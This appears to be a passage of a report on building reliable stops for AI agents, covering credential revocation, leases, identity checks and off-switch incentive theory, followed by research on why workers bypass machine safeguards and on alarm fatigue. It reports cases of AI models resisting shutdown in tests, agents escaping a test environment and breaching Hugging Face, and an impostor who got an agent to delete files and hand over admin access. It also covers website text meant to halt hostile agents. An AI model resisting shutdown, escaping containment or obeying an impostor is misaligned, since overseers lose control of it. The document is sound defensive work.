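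The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, published interim advice on agents in August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the agency warns that constraints can get lost in compaction, suggests repeating critical instructions, and tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone. Repetition might have kept Yue's agent from starting, but the model may not follow even a repeated instruction.

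### What the stop has to reach

A software agent needs **interruptibility**, which means that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls that let them do this. The stop therefore has to run outside the loop of model and tools, with privileges that the agent lacks. For example, a stop that works by changing the agent's permissions file is not outside the loop if the agent can edit that file.

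Ending the agent's program often isn't enough to stop its work. A program can start other programs, called child processes, which may keep running after it ends. For example, if an agent launched a script to email 3,000 suppliers, the script may keep sending emails after the agent's program has ended. Running the agent and everything it starts inside one container or virtual machine, a closed-off part of a computer, lets an administrator halt them all together. Some servers also restart any program that ends unexpectedly, so the stop has to switch off this automatic restart.

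Work that the agent has scheduled can restart it after a stop. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a review that uses OpenClaw as its case study, describes that program's two mechanisms for recurring work, cron and heartbeat, and notes that an agent's workspace and other stored state may persist between interactions. OpenClaw's heartbeat starts new work, unlike the wireless handset's heartbeat, which permits the forklift to move. If someone ends the program at night but leaves the schedule in place, the agent may resume in the morning with the same faulty instructions in its files.

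The agent's credentials, the digital keys it uses to log in to other services, also remain valid after the program stops. A child process or a second copy of the agent may hold the same keys, so the services have to stop accepting them. The stop should also be able to cut the agent's network access in case a service keeps accepting the keys.

The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", and Turner reports that the agency thinks this may take more than stopping the AI process. It recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and break the connection between the agent and the model. Without the model, an agent cannot choose its next step, but a script that is already running can continue. The agency's strictest level of network restriction allows no outside connection and keeps the model on a local machine, so the stop has to act on the machine itself.

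The agency also advises giving each agent its own identity. If the warehouse's agent logs in as the purchasing manager, revoking its access also locks her out, so somebody may hesitate to revoke it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a similar problem on a much larger scale in June 2026. Perez recounts that the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

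In the incidents Perez analysed, the missing element for agents, as for vehicles and robots, was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. This is consistent with how many places a stop has to reach. The NCSC's advice may change, since the agency is working on formal guidance to replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### The order of the steps

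The stop should begin by blocking new actions. This is easiest if all tool calls pass through a gateway, a separate program that forwards or refuses each call. Like the forklift's safety controller, the gateway can block an action no matter what the model requests. Closing the gateway takes one command and destroys nothing, so people can do it on suspicion alone.

The second step is to revoke the agent's credentials, because some calls may not go through the gateway. The third is to cancel queued work, including scheduled jobs, emails waiting in an outbox and tasks the agent has handed to other agents. This step comes after blocking new actions because the agent could otherwise refill the queue.

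Then the operators isolate the machine by cutting every network connection except the one that carries the logs out. They should freeze the machine instead of switching it off, since its working memory may hold the only record of what the agent was about to do.

The fifth step is to preserve those logs. The NCSC asks for the agent's transcripts and its access, network and proxy logs, all immutable where possible. If the logs stream continuously to a server the agent can't modify, this step involves little more than copying them. If they are stored on the agent's own machine, the agent or an intruder may already have altered them.

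Checking and reversing the agent's effects should wait until the agent has stopped and the records that investigators need have been saved. Reversal changes those records, and an agent that is still active may redo whatever people undo. The check should use the records of the services the agent acted on, such as suppliers' order books, because the agent's own account of its work may be wrong. A person or a separate program should do the reversing.

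How much people can reverse after stopping an agent depends on choices the designer made much earlier. A warehouse can cancel an order that has not shipped, but it cannot recall an email, only send a correction. A two-minute delay on outgoing email would let the stop catch most of a faulty batch. If the agent can move emails to a trash folder but cannot empty it, a mistaken deletion is easy to repair. Grouping related actions, such as an order, its payment and its lorry booking, also helps because one command can then undo them all.

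In an emergency, a person should not have to work through this list by hand. One command should start the first four steps, and a step that fails must not delay the others. For example, the command must still revoke the credentials if the gateway doesn't respond.

### Pausing, narrowing and terminating

Many problems with an agent don't require a full stop. If the agent has booked one lorry for the wrong day, the supervisor may want to pause the agent while she investigates.

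| Response | What changes | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | the agent takes no new steps but keeps its memory and credentials | an unclear situation that someone can check within minutes | scheduled jobs and child processes may go on, and the credentials still work |
| Narrowing permissions | the agent goes on working with fewer tools, for example read-only access | a fault in one task while the others run normally | what remains may still do harm, such as passing on confidential data |
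| Terminating | the program ends and loses its access | signs of an intruder, or actions far outside the task | work stays half done, and evidence in memory disappears unless someone saves it first |

Pausing an agent resembles a category 2 stop on a machine, which leaves the power on. A pause is convenient because the agent stays ready to resume, but a fault can restart it. If a pause lasts longer than a few minutes, the operators should also revoke the agent's credentials and issue new ones when it resumes.

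Narrowing suits agents because their permissions can be removed separately. The forklift has no close equivalent, except perhaps driving at walking pace. The supervisor can take away the agent's right to place orders and still let it answer emails, so she loses less by acting early. But she has to know which permissions matter. If the agent can still run commands on the computer, it may be able to reach the ordering system another way.

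Terminating an agent is not always safe. An agent moving stock records between databases may have deleted a record from the old one but not yet written it to the new one, and stopping it then would lose the record. It is better for the database to treat both changes as one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. Where this is impossible, the stop can leave in place, for a few seconds, only the permission needed to finish or cancel the current step. A separate clean-up program should hold that permission, because the agent itself may be at fault.

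### How many calls get through

No stop takes effect instantly. The number of calls that an agent can still make is

n = r × t

where r is the number of calls per second and t is the time in seconds until the services refuse them. This has the same form as the first term of the truck's stopping distance, the stretch it covers at full speed before the brakes begin to act.

If the agent makes five calls a second and revocation takes four seconds to reach every service, the agent can make

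n = 5 × 4 = 20

more calls. Now suppose that the administrator only blocks the issue of new credentials. The agent still holds a credential that is valid for 15 minutes, and if it received this credential just before the stop, it can make

n = 5 × 15 × 60 = 4,500

calls. The administrator's screen might say "access blocked" the whole time. If the stop comes at a random moment in the credential's life, the average is half as many, which is still 2,250.

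This mistake is easy to make because many services check only a credential's expiry time and a digital signature showing that a trusted server issued it. Not checking with that server at each call keeps them fast, but they continue to accept a revoked credential until it expires. Either the services or the gateway must check credentials against a list of revoked ones, or credentials must expire much sooner.

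The time people take usually matters more than the four seconds. Yue spent three minutes typing messages. In that time, an agent making five calls a second would make 900 calls before anyone had triggered a working stop. Ten copies of it working at the same rate would make 9,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that, according to the agency's earlier guidance, problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions.

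A designer can also reduce r. If the gateway lets through at most one order every ten seconds, the 15-minute credential allows at most 90 orders instead of 4,500. But one call may delete a whole folder, so the gateway should also limit what a single call can do, for example by capping the value of an order or the number of files in a deletion. A long export that a service accepted before the revocation may still run to completion, so the stop has to cancel it at the service.

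### Permissions that run out

Revocation works only if the command arrives. The network may be down, or the agent may have overloaded the server that handles revocations. A **lease** is a permission that expires after a short time unless a separate service renews it, so the agent loses access without any command having to arrive. The forklift's wireless handset works the same way.

Suppose each lease lasts 30 seconds and the service renews it every 10 seconds. When the renewals stop, the current lease has 20 to 30 seconds left, which allows 100 to 150 calls at five per second. That is more than the 20 calls after a successful revocation, but far fewer than 4,500. It makes sense to use both, because the lease limits the damage if the revocation fails.

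A shorter lease lets fewer calls through. A six-second lease renewed every two seconds allows only 20 to 30, but it also halts the agent whenever the network is interrupted for six seconds. If these spurious stops happen often enough, someone will be tempted to extend the lease to a day. As with the wireless handset, the right length depends on how long interruptions usually last.

An agent that can renew its own lease effectively has permanent permission. The renewing service should therefore run elsewhere and renew only while certain conditions hold, for instance that logs are arriving and a named person is on duty. If the supervisor goes home and nobody takes over, the agent stops automatically. The services that accept the lease must check its expiry against their own clocks, since the agent may be able to change the clock on its machine.

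Turner reports that the NCSC's August advice similarly recommends the shortest viable lifetime for credentials, and proxies that add the credential to a request so that the agent never holds it. With such a proxy, an agent has no key to copy to another machine. The agency also suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more people are there to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work.

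### Who may stop an agent

A stop command for an agent can come from anywhere on the network, unlike a press of the forklift's red button, so the system has to check who sent it. This check should run outside the model.

An experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues, 2026) used an agent that took instructions over Discord, a chat service, from an owner called Chris. A researcher who was not the owner changed their display name to "Chris". In a channel where the agent had already dealt with this researcher, it compared the account's fixed user ID with the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a different channel under the same false name, where the agent accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access.

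Shapira and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, writing the owner's user number into the agent's standing instructions. That would probably have stopped this impostor. But the model would still make the comparison, and a long conversation or a persuasive message might lead it to skip the check. An ordinary program can compare the two numbers the same way every time, before the message reaches the model.

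The impostor gained three powers at once, only one of which was the power to stop the agent. The owner lost some time to the shutdown but may never recover the deleted files. A stop command should therefore only stop the agent. Deleting data, changing the owner and restarting the agent need separate commands with stricter checks.

Because the commands are separate, the warehouse could give every employee a pause button that works with their normal login, while allowing only two or three named people to resume the work or terminate the agent. A prank pause would only delay a few orders. Each command should carry a timestamp and a sequence number, as with the wireless handset, or somebody could record a genuine stop and send it again later.

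If the company's login service has failed, perhaps because of the agent, nobody can log in to press the stop button. There should be a second way to stop the agent without the login service, such as a sealed emergency account or a switch in the server room that cuts the agent's machine off from the network. Leases help here too, because the service that renews them will also be locked out, so they will expire and the agent will stop.

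### Halting somebody else's agent

The warehouse may also need protection from agents it does not run. A competitor's agent might copy its price list, or a fraudster's agent might place false orders. The warehouse has no access to these agents' programs or credentials and controls only its own website.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured whether text on a website can make such an agent halt. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 prompts that each give an agent a harmful task, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses, on one of seven test websites. They placed a halting text on the second page the agent visited and counted how often the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the text, before taking any harmful action. They excluded trials in which the agent had already refused on its own.

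They compared four kinds of text: a handwritten command, a legal notice citing computer-crime laws, a string of characters that a program had optimised against another model, and AUTOGUARD. AUTOGUARD came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to judge its own task illegitimate. To see whether the texts also stopped legitimate agents, they ran 250 harmless tasks on one model, GPT-5.2.

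| Text on the page | Harmful agents halted, average over all set-ups | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| AUTOGUARD | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The best single result was 98.11%, for AUTOGUARD against an agent that used the model Grok-4.3 and could also process images. The averages are far lower because results depend heavily on the model. Over all four texts, GPT-5.2 halted in 46.2% of cases and Gemma4 in 8.9%. An agent's owner can also tell it in advance to ignore halting text. When Lee and colleagues gave Grok-4.3 standing instructions to do so, AUTOGUARD's raw success rate, which counts every trial, fell from 71.27% to 31.07%. The legal notice almost never worked (0.16%) on a model whose makers had removed its safety training, but AUTOGUARD still halted that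 model in 39.47% of trials.

These numbers are generous estimates of what a website could achieve. In the benchmark, every agent that had not already refused received the text, but a real agent might never open the page or might cut the text off. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they measured whether the agent halted, not whether it had succeeded in doing harm. Another serious problem is that the handwritten command stopped nearly every agent doing a harmless task, so a shop that put it on its pages would turn away customers who shop through an agent.

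This kind of stop comes from outside the agent, but like Yue's messages, it is text and works only if the model complies. It may be useful on a few sensitive pages, such as account settings or bulk downloads, where Lee and colleagues also suggest putting it. The website's owner can also make the server refuse the requests, for example by locking the account or blocking the connection. This is a stronger measure because it works on any model.

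The owner of an affected system may have to act without knowing whose agent is involved. Perez recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. In its August advice, the NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents easy to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages, so that anyone who notices a problem knows whom to contact. This helps with agents that malfunction, but fraudsters won't identify theirs. After several incidents in tests of advanced models, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

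### Whether an agent has a reason to resist

In controlled tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Years earlier, theorists had asked how an agent could develop this behavior without anyone intending it, and what would give it a reason not to interfere.

An agent may learn to avoid being interrupted. Suppose it learns by trial which of two suppliers to use. A completed order from the cheap supplier is worth 10 points, and one from the expensive supplier is worth 6. The purchasing manager interrupts half of the cheap orders to check the quality, and an interrupted order is worth nothing. An agent that averages its actual results values the cheap supplier at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points, so the interruptions lead it to switch to the expensive one.

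*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if it learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. The paper proves that some learning methods already have this property. One is Q-learning, a common method that values each step as if the agent will take the best available step next, whatever it actually did. After placing a cheap order, the best next step is to complete it, so the order keeps its value of 10. A related method, Sarsa, uses the step that actually followed, which may be the interruption, so it needs a small change to become safely interruptible. The interruptions must also leave the agent enough chances to try all its options.

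The proof assumes that the interruption takes effect, so it covers what an agent learns from working stops but doesn't establish whether a particular stop works. Most agents built on language models also don't learn from each interruption while running. But their developers train the models on many tasks beforehand, and a similar bias could arise if that training scores every interrupted task as a failure.

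*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues, models an agent that shares a human's goals but is uncertain what they are. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Say the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

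on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a human who knows the true value, the human permits the good action and prevents the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring scores 4 points more than acting, so the agent has an incentive to keep the off switch working. The gain comes entirely from the 40% of cases in which the agent would have done harm without detecting it.

Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, in both kinds of case, some good actions are lost and some bad ones go ahead. Deferring is then worth

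0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Deferring to a human who makes one mistake in ten decisions is worth 5. At four mistakes in ten it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that error rate it is worth less. Its value also falls to 2 if the human allows everything, as a person may do after too many approval prompts.

The agent's confidence erodes the gain from the other side. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the action is good. As long as p is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so the gain from deferring is

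10 × (1 − p − e)

| Agent's estimate p | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring to a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Deferring to a human is worthwhile only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent thinks it is itself. An agent that is 99% sure it is right gains almost nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses 0.9 points by deferring to a fallible one.

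If the agent's estimate is right, this does little harm, since the action is nearly always good. But suppose the agent estimates the probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.6. It acts at once and scores 2 points on average, when deferring to the fallible human would have scored 5. The agent can't detect the mistake from its own calculation, which favors acting. The game is a simplification, and language models don't necessarily weigh their options this way. The example still gives a reason to put the stop in the gateway and the credentials, where it works however sure the agent is.

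## Why people disable stops and ignore alarms

People in many workplaces would be tempted to use the forklift's "disable safety" setting. Surveys in Germany and Britain suggest that people regularly bypass protective devices, mostly to get a particular job done. People also stop responding to alarms that are nearly always wrong.

### How common bypassing is

The figure safety publications repeat most often is that people have tampered with about 37% of the protective devices on machines. It comes from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study of metalworking firms for Germany's statutory accident insurers. The full report, available from the insurers' umbrella association, DGUV, gives the figure as "nearly 37%" and counts both permanent and temporary bypasses. It uses "tampering" to mean essentially the same thing as bypassing.

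The 37% figure is an average of opinions, though. The DGUV questionnaire asked what percentage of protective devices were, "in your opinion", bypassed permanently and what percentage temporarily. About 65% of the 940 respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were attending training courses. The firms' own safety specialists, who probably knew the machines best, estimated the share at just under a third.

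Inspectors also examined 202 machines on which they had found a bypass or an employee had pointed one out. Because every machine in the sample had a bypass, the sample can't show how common bypassing is. Bypassing was often easy. It took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the bypasses required no special tool or key. About 90% could be undone quickly, but when people had bypassed a device for one particular task, they left the bypass in place for automatic operation in more than two thirds of cases. The machines were not especially old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. They had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though DGUV does not attribute all of these to the bypass.

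The sample probably overrepresents bypasses that an inspector can see, such as a removed switch. An inspector walking past the forklift wouldn't notice that somebody had chosen "disable safety" in a menu.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), collected 839 answers, mostly from safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. The respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently.

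The 37% and 27% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first survey counted protective devices and the second counted machines. If ten machines have four guards each, and someone has bypassed one guard on five of them, half the machines are affected but only an eighth of the guards. The newer survey also covered all industries. Its estimate for wood and metal processing, the closest match to the original study, was 39.6% of machines. More respondents thought bypassing had declined over ten years (57.3%) than thought it had increased (18.5%), which is weak evidence of improvement. The survey recruited people partly through trade fairs and social media, so it may have attracted those with a particular interest in the subject.

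*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a smaller study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), looked at computer-controlled machine tools. Managers, supervisors and operators all described defeating the interlocks as the norm. They did it when setting up the machine, testing a program, clearing metal chips and removing rough edges from parts. HSE warns that the findings may not hold for the rest of the engineering industry.

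Nobody seems to have a reliable count of injuries caused by bypassing. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassing and cites the newer survey as its source. But respondents to that survey reported whether an accident had ever happened at their company (25.7% said yes), not how many had, so the 10,000 figure must depend on some further estimate.

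People bypass some kinds of device much more than others. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people bypassed movable guards frequently or permanently, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers. DGUV explains that workers generally find devices like light barriers less of a hindrance. The same would normally be true of a laser scanner on a forklift, since nobody has to open or close it, but plastic wrap can make the scanner a hindrance too.

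### Looking for the motive in advance

A designer can look for reasons people might bypass a device before anyone uses it. DGUV's research institute developed a method for this. The method became part of ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks, according to *MaSeM*, DGUV's page about the web version.

The method uses a table with one row for each task, from first start-up to troubleshooting. In the version in *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster by the safety equipment maker Pilz, the designer first marks the operating modes in which a task can take place, such as automatic operation, set-up or service. The designer checks whether the task is permissible in those modes, then whether a person can do it without defeating the protection. The designer then scores the benefit of a bypass as 0 for none, + for minor or ++ for substantial. Possible benefits include speed, convenience, a better view,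 less walking and fewer interruptions.

DGUV's *A new app* (2018) treats "even the most minor benefit" as a sign of an incentive to defeat a safety device. Under its procedure, the designer first tries to remove any incentive by changing the machine or adding an operating mode. The designer makes the device harder to bypass, for example with switches that are harder to trick, only if the incentive can't be removed. Removing the incentive comes first because, according to an earlier amendment to the standard, ISO (2007), an operating mode that lets people do every foreseeable task safely and efficiently can prevent any defeat.

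ISO 14119 covers interlocks on guards, but the same steps work for a scanner. For the forklift, assuming that it has no hand control with an enabling switch, the table might look like this:

| Task | Mode | Possible with the scanner on? | What a bypass gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | automatic | yes, but with needless stops near the wrapping machine | fewer interruptions (++), faster deliveries (++) |
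| Clearing wrap | automatic, truck waiting | yes | no wait for the truck to restart (+) |
| Recovering a stuck truck | manual | no, if a rack post is inside the inner zone | the truck can move at all (++) |
| Maintenance | service | cleaning yes, a brake test with a technician walking alongside no | a close view of the brake at work (++) |

The third row is the most urgent design fault. If the truck has stopped with a rack post in its inner zone, the scanner blocks the movement that would free it. Whoever clears the aisle must either bypass the scanner or drag two tonnes of truck and pallet by hand. DGUV found a similar problem with real machines. For about 30 to 40% of the machines that people had bypassed for automatic operation or set-up, there was no safe way to do the work without a bypass.

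Normal driving goes on all day, but a designer might give it less attention because it is possible with the scanner on. If wrap stops the truck 40 times a shift for 20 seconds each time, the truck loses 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A bypass that takes 12 minutes to set up, the average in the German sample, would save more time than that by the end of the first shift.

The gain column doesn't measure danger, which has to be assessed separately. Bypassing the scanner to clear wrap offers the smallest gain in the table but could be the most dangerous of the four bypasses. The scanner keeps the truck still by detecting the person cutting the plastic off the wheel. With the scanner bypassed, the truck may drive off as soon as the wheel is free.

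A designer filling in this table at a desk will probably miss some rows. The people who recover stuck trucks know how they do it, and *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* argues that involving operators makes the evaluation more realistic. The paper's tool also lists failing to involve workers as a possible incentive to bypass. Operators may be reluctant to describe a bypass that could get them into trouble, so it helps to ask which tasks are awkward rather than who switched off what.

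### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

The wrap is an unusually obvious source of needless alarms. But even a detector that rarely makes a mistake can give mostly false alarms when hazards are rare.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of hazards and wrongly raises an alarm on 2% of safe checks, and suppose one check in 10,000 involves a real hazard. In a million checks there are 100 hazards and 999,900 safe checks. The detector gives

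100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

and

999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998 false alarms,

which is about 202 false alarms for each true one. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

P = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of checks with a hazard, d is the share of hazards the detector catches, and f is the share of safe checks on which it raises an alarm. Here P is about 0.5%. An alarm can therefore come from a detector that is right 98% of the time on safe checks and still be wrong 199 times out of 200.

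| Detector | True alarms per million checks | False alarms per million checks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, errs on 2% of safe checks | 99 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Catches 100%, errs on 2% | 100 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Catches 99%, errs on 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 49.7% |

Nearly all checks happen when there is no hazard, so catching every hazard barely changes the share of alarms that are true. Cutting the false alarm rate on those safe checks to 0.01% makes about half the alarms true.

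Suppose the forklift makes one such check every ten seconds. In an eight-hour shift it makes 2,880 checks and raises about 58 false alarms, while a real hazard comes up about once in three and a half shifts. A supervisor with five trucks gets 288 false alarms a shift, or one every 100 seconds. If checking the camera picture takes 20 seconds, answering every alarm would take 96 minutes, a fifth of the shift. On most days this would turn up one or two hazards at most, so a supervisor who stops looking after a week isn't necessarily careless.

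The calculation treats each check as independent, but a strip of wrap hanging in front of the scanner for half a minute would set off the alarm on three checks in a row. This makes the alarms come in bursts but doesn't change the long-run proportion.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a demanding computer task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants answered a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were true, so the 25% group answered far fewer than the 75% group. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

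Matching is a poor strategy when a missed hazard is serious. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers three quarters of them at random misses a quarter of the real hazards, though answering the rest would take little extra work. Matching would be much worse with very unreliable alarms. A supervisor who matched the first detector's 0.5% would answer one alarm in 200 and respond to about 0.5 of every 100 hazards, compared with about 49 with the third detector. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment went no lower than 25% and the students did it at a screen, where nobody could be injured. It does suggest that, for the supervisor's response, reducing false alarms can save more people than making the detector catch the last 1% of hazards. That last 1% still matters for the automatic stop, because false alarms don't make it less likely to respond.

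False alarms and missed hazards affect people differently. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, separates **compliance**, acting when the alarm sounds, from **reliance**, continuing other work while the alarm is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed hazards to reduce reliance. A supervisor who had heard many false alarms would ignore the next alarm, while one whose system had missed a worker would keep checking the cameras.

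Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target while watching a set of gauges with an automatic alarm. An alarm that tended to miss faults reduced only reliance, as expected. An alarm prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. People seem to take false alarms as a sign that the whole system is poor, perhaps because false alarms are so noticeable, while people may never learn of a miss. The experiment was small and used only students, who lost points for a miss rather than risking injury. On a forklift without an automatic stop, a single miss could easily do more harm than thousands of false alarms.

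Intensive care has some of the best data on how many alarms people face at work. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. There were 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed. Experts reviewed 12,671 alarms warning of serious heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. Drew and colleagues attribute the excess alarms to unsuitable settings, the patients' conditions and weaknesses in the detection software.

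For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and measured how quickly they responded to alarms. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study can't establish that the alarms caused the delay, because patients with many alarms often need more care and the nurses may have been busier at those times.

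Frequent false alarms may not always lead people to ignore real ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore real ones. This is probably because controllers already watch the aircraft on radar, so they can judge a warning at a glance and have often noticed the conflict before it sounds. People who can check an alarm quickly may not need to rely on how often it has been right before. Checking is harder for the forklift supervisor, who has to find the right camera among several, and would be harder still for a supervisor with only a tone and a red icon.

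### Discipline or design

Many safety specialists think it is mostly a mistake to blame the person who made a bypass, though that is the usual response. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022), written with two German accident-insurance bodies, Hofmann attributes most bypassing to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept. In *What do we really mean when we say ‘behavioural safety’?*, written for a British safety charity, Leathley objects to programmes that reward safe behaviour and "re-educate" unsafe workers as though they were rats in a maze. She would rather design systems that make safe behaviour natural.

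In the surveys, bypasses cluster around tasks that safeguards tend to obstruct, which suggests that poor design is a more important cause than indiscipline. Careless people would be expected to bypass safeguards whatever the task. In the newer German survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often bypass safeguards, ahead of set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). All three often require someone to watch a moving machine closely. The tasks in the British study were similar, and according to a trade-press account of it, *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, poor machine design was a major influence and guards often hampered the work.

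In the 2006 study, 83% thought a bypass benefited the company and only 3% saw it as a sporting challenge, so very few operators seem to do it for the thrill. In about a tenth of cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to bypass the protection, and some machines came with a means of doing so, such as a key or a code.

But machine design doesn't explain every bypass. If 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job, the other 60 to 70% did, and people bypassed their safeguards anyway. Most people also left the bypass in place after finishing the awkward task, though nothing about the task required that.

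Operators may have thought the bypass posed little danger. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. DGUV suggests that operators learn to see the bypass as harmless because they work shift after shift without an accident. But that experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. If a bypass causes an injury once in 2,000 shifts on average, someone who works 220 shifts a year has about a 90% chance of going a year without one. The inspectors could still be overestimating the danger, since it is their job to look for it.

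DGUV concludes from the newer survey that managers' attitudes also matter a great deal. Where a superior had known about the bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of their company's machines were affected, compared with 22.9% where no superior had known. Respondents in the first group were also about twice as likely to report an accident from bypassing (36.8% against 17.9%).

The comparison is partly circular, because a superior can know about a bypass only where there has been one. It may also reflect company size, since small firms had both more bypassing and more tolerance of it. But even if the whole difference came from managers' attitudes, stricter managers would lower the share of affected machines by only about 10 percentage points, a reduction of less than a third.

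Design therefore seems to be the main reason people start bypassing a device, while supervision and habit have more influence on whether they continue. Respondents to the newer survey wanted improvements in both design and management. Asked what helps most, 72.4% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment from management, while 48.8% wanted tougher action against those responsible.

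Punishment alone may not stop people from bypassing a safety device, because they can hide the bypass. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, reports anecdotal evidence that operators may go on defeating interlocks even after enforcement action. If a bypass takes only a minute to undo, they can remove it before an inspection and restore it afterwards. In the 2006 study, 30% of operators said they sometimes concealed a fault and fixed it themselves, and 5% did not know that somebody had bypassed the machine they were working on. If wrap still hangs from the warehouse's pallets, the night shift may switch off the scanner even under threat of dismissal, and not tell the day shift.

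## Reducing needless stops and alarms without missing hazards

If the truck stopped only for real obstacles, the night shift would have little reason to switch off the scanner. But several common fixes for needless stops also make the scanner slower or less sensitive to people, so it matters which fix the warehouse tries first.

### The order of repair

The warehouse should start with the physical cause. For example, the wrapping machine could weld the loose end of the film to the layer beneath it, and the scanner would still detect people as well as before. If the stops continue, a technician should check the sensor for a dirty window, a bent bracket or a failing receiver. After that, the designer can refine the logic that turns a measurement into a stop or an alarm. The designer should change the threshold, such as the length of the inner zone, last because moving it changes which real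 hazards the truck stops for.

Hospitals can follow the same order with blood-oxygen sensors. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), a study in a Kenyan neonatal unit, discusses changes to alarm limits and delays, but also recommends sensors made for premature babies, careful placement, and protection from outside light and movement. These measures improve the reading itself, so they can reduce alarms without delaying warnings.

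Changing the threshold takes a minute and works immediately, but it can also remove alarms and stops that are needed. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* summarises an analysis of more than 150,000 hours of recordings from general wards, in which setting the low-oxygen limit at 80% instead of 88% would have removed 88% of the alarms. The figure doesn't show how many of those alarms concerned patients who needed help. On the forklift, shortening the inner zone to 1.2 m would prevent many stops caused by plastic wrap, but a loaded truck needs 1.8 m.

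The most frequent alarms are a sensible place to start. In a dissertation on one company's alarm records, Hills found that they also distort the performance figures, so a single chattering sensor can hide whether the rest of the system is getting better or worse.

### Which signals should be alarms

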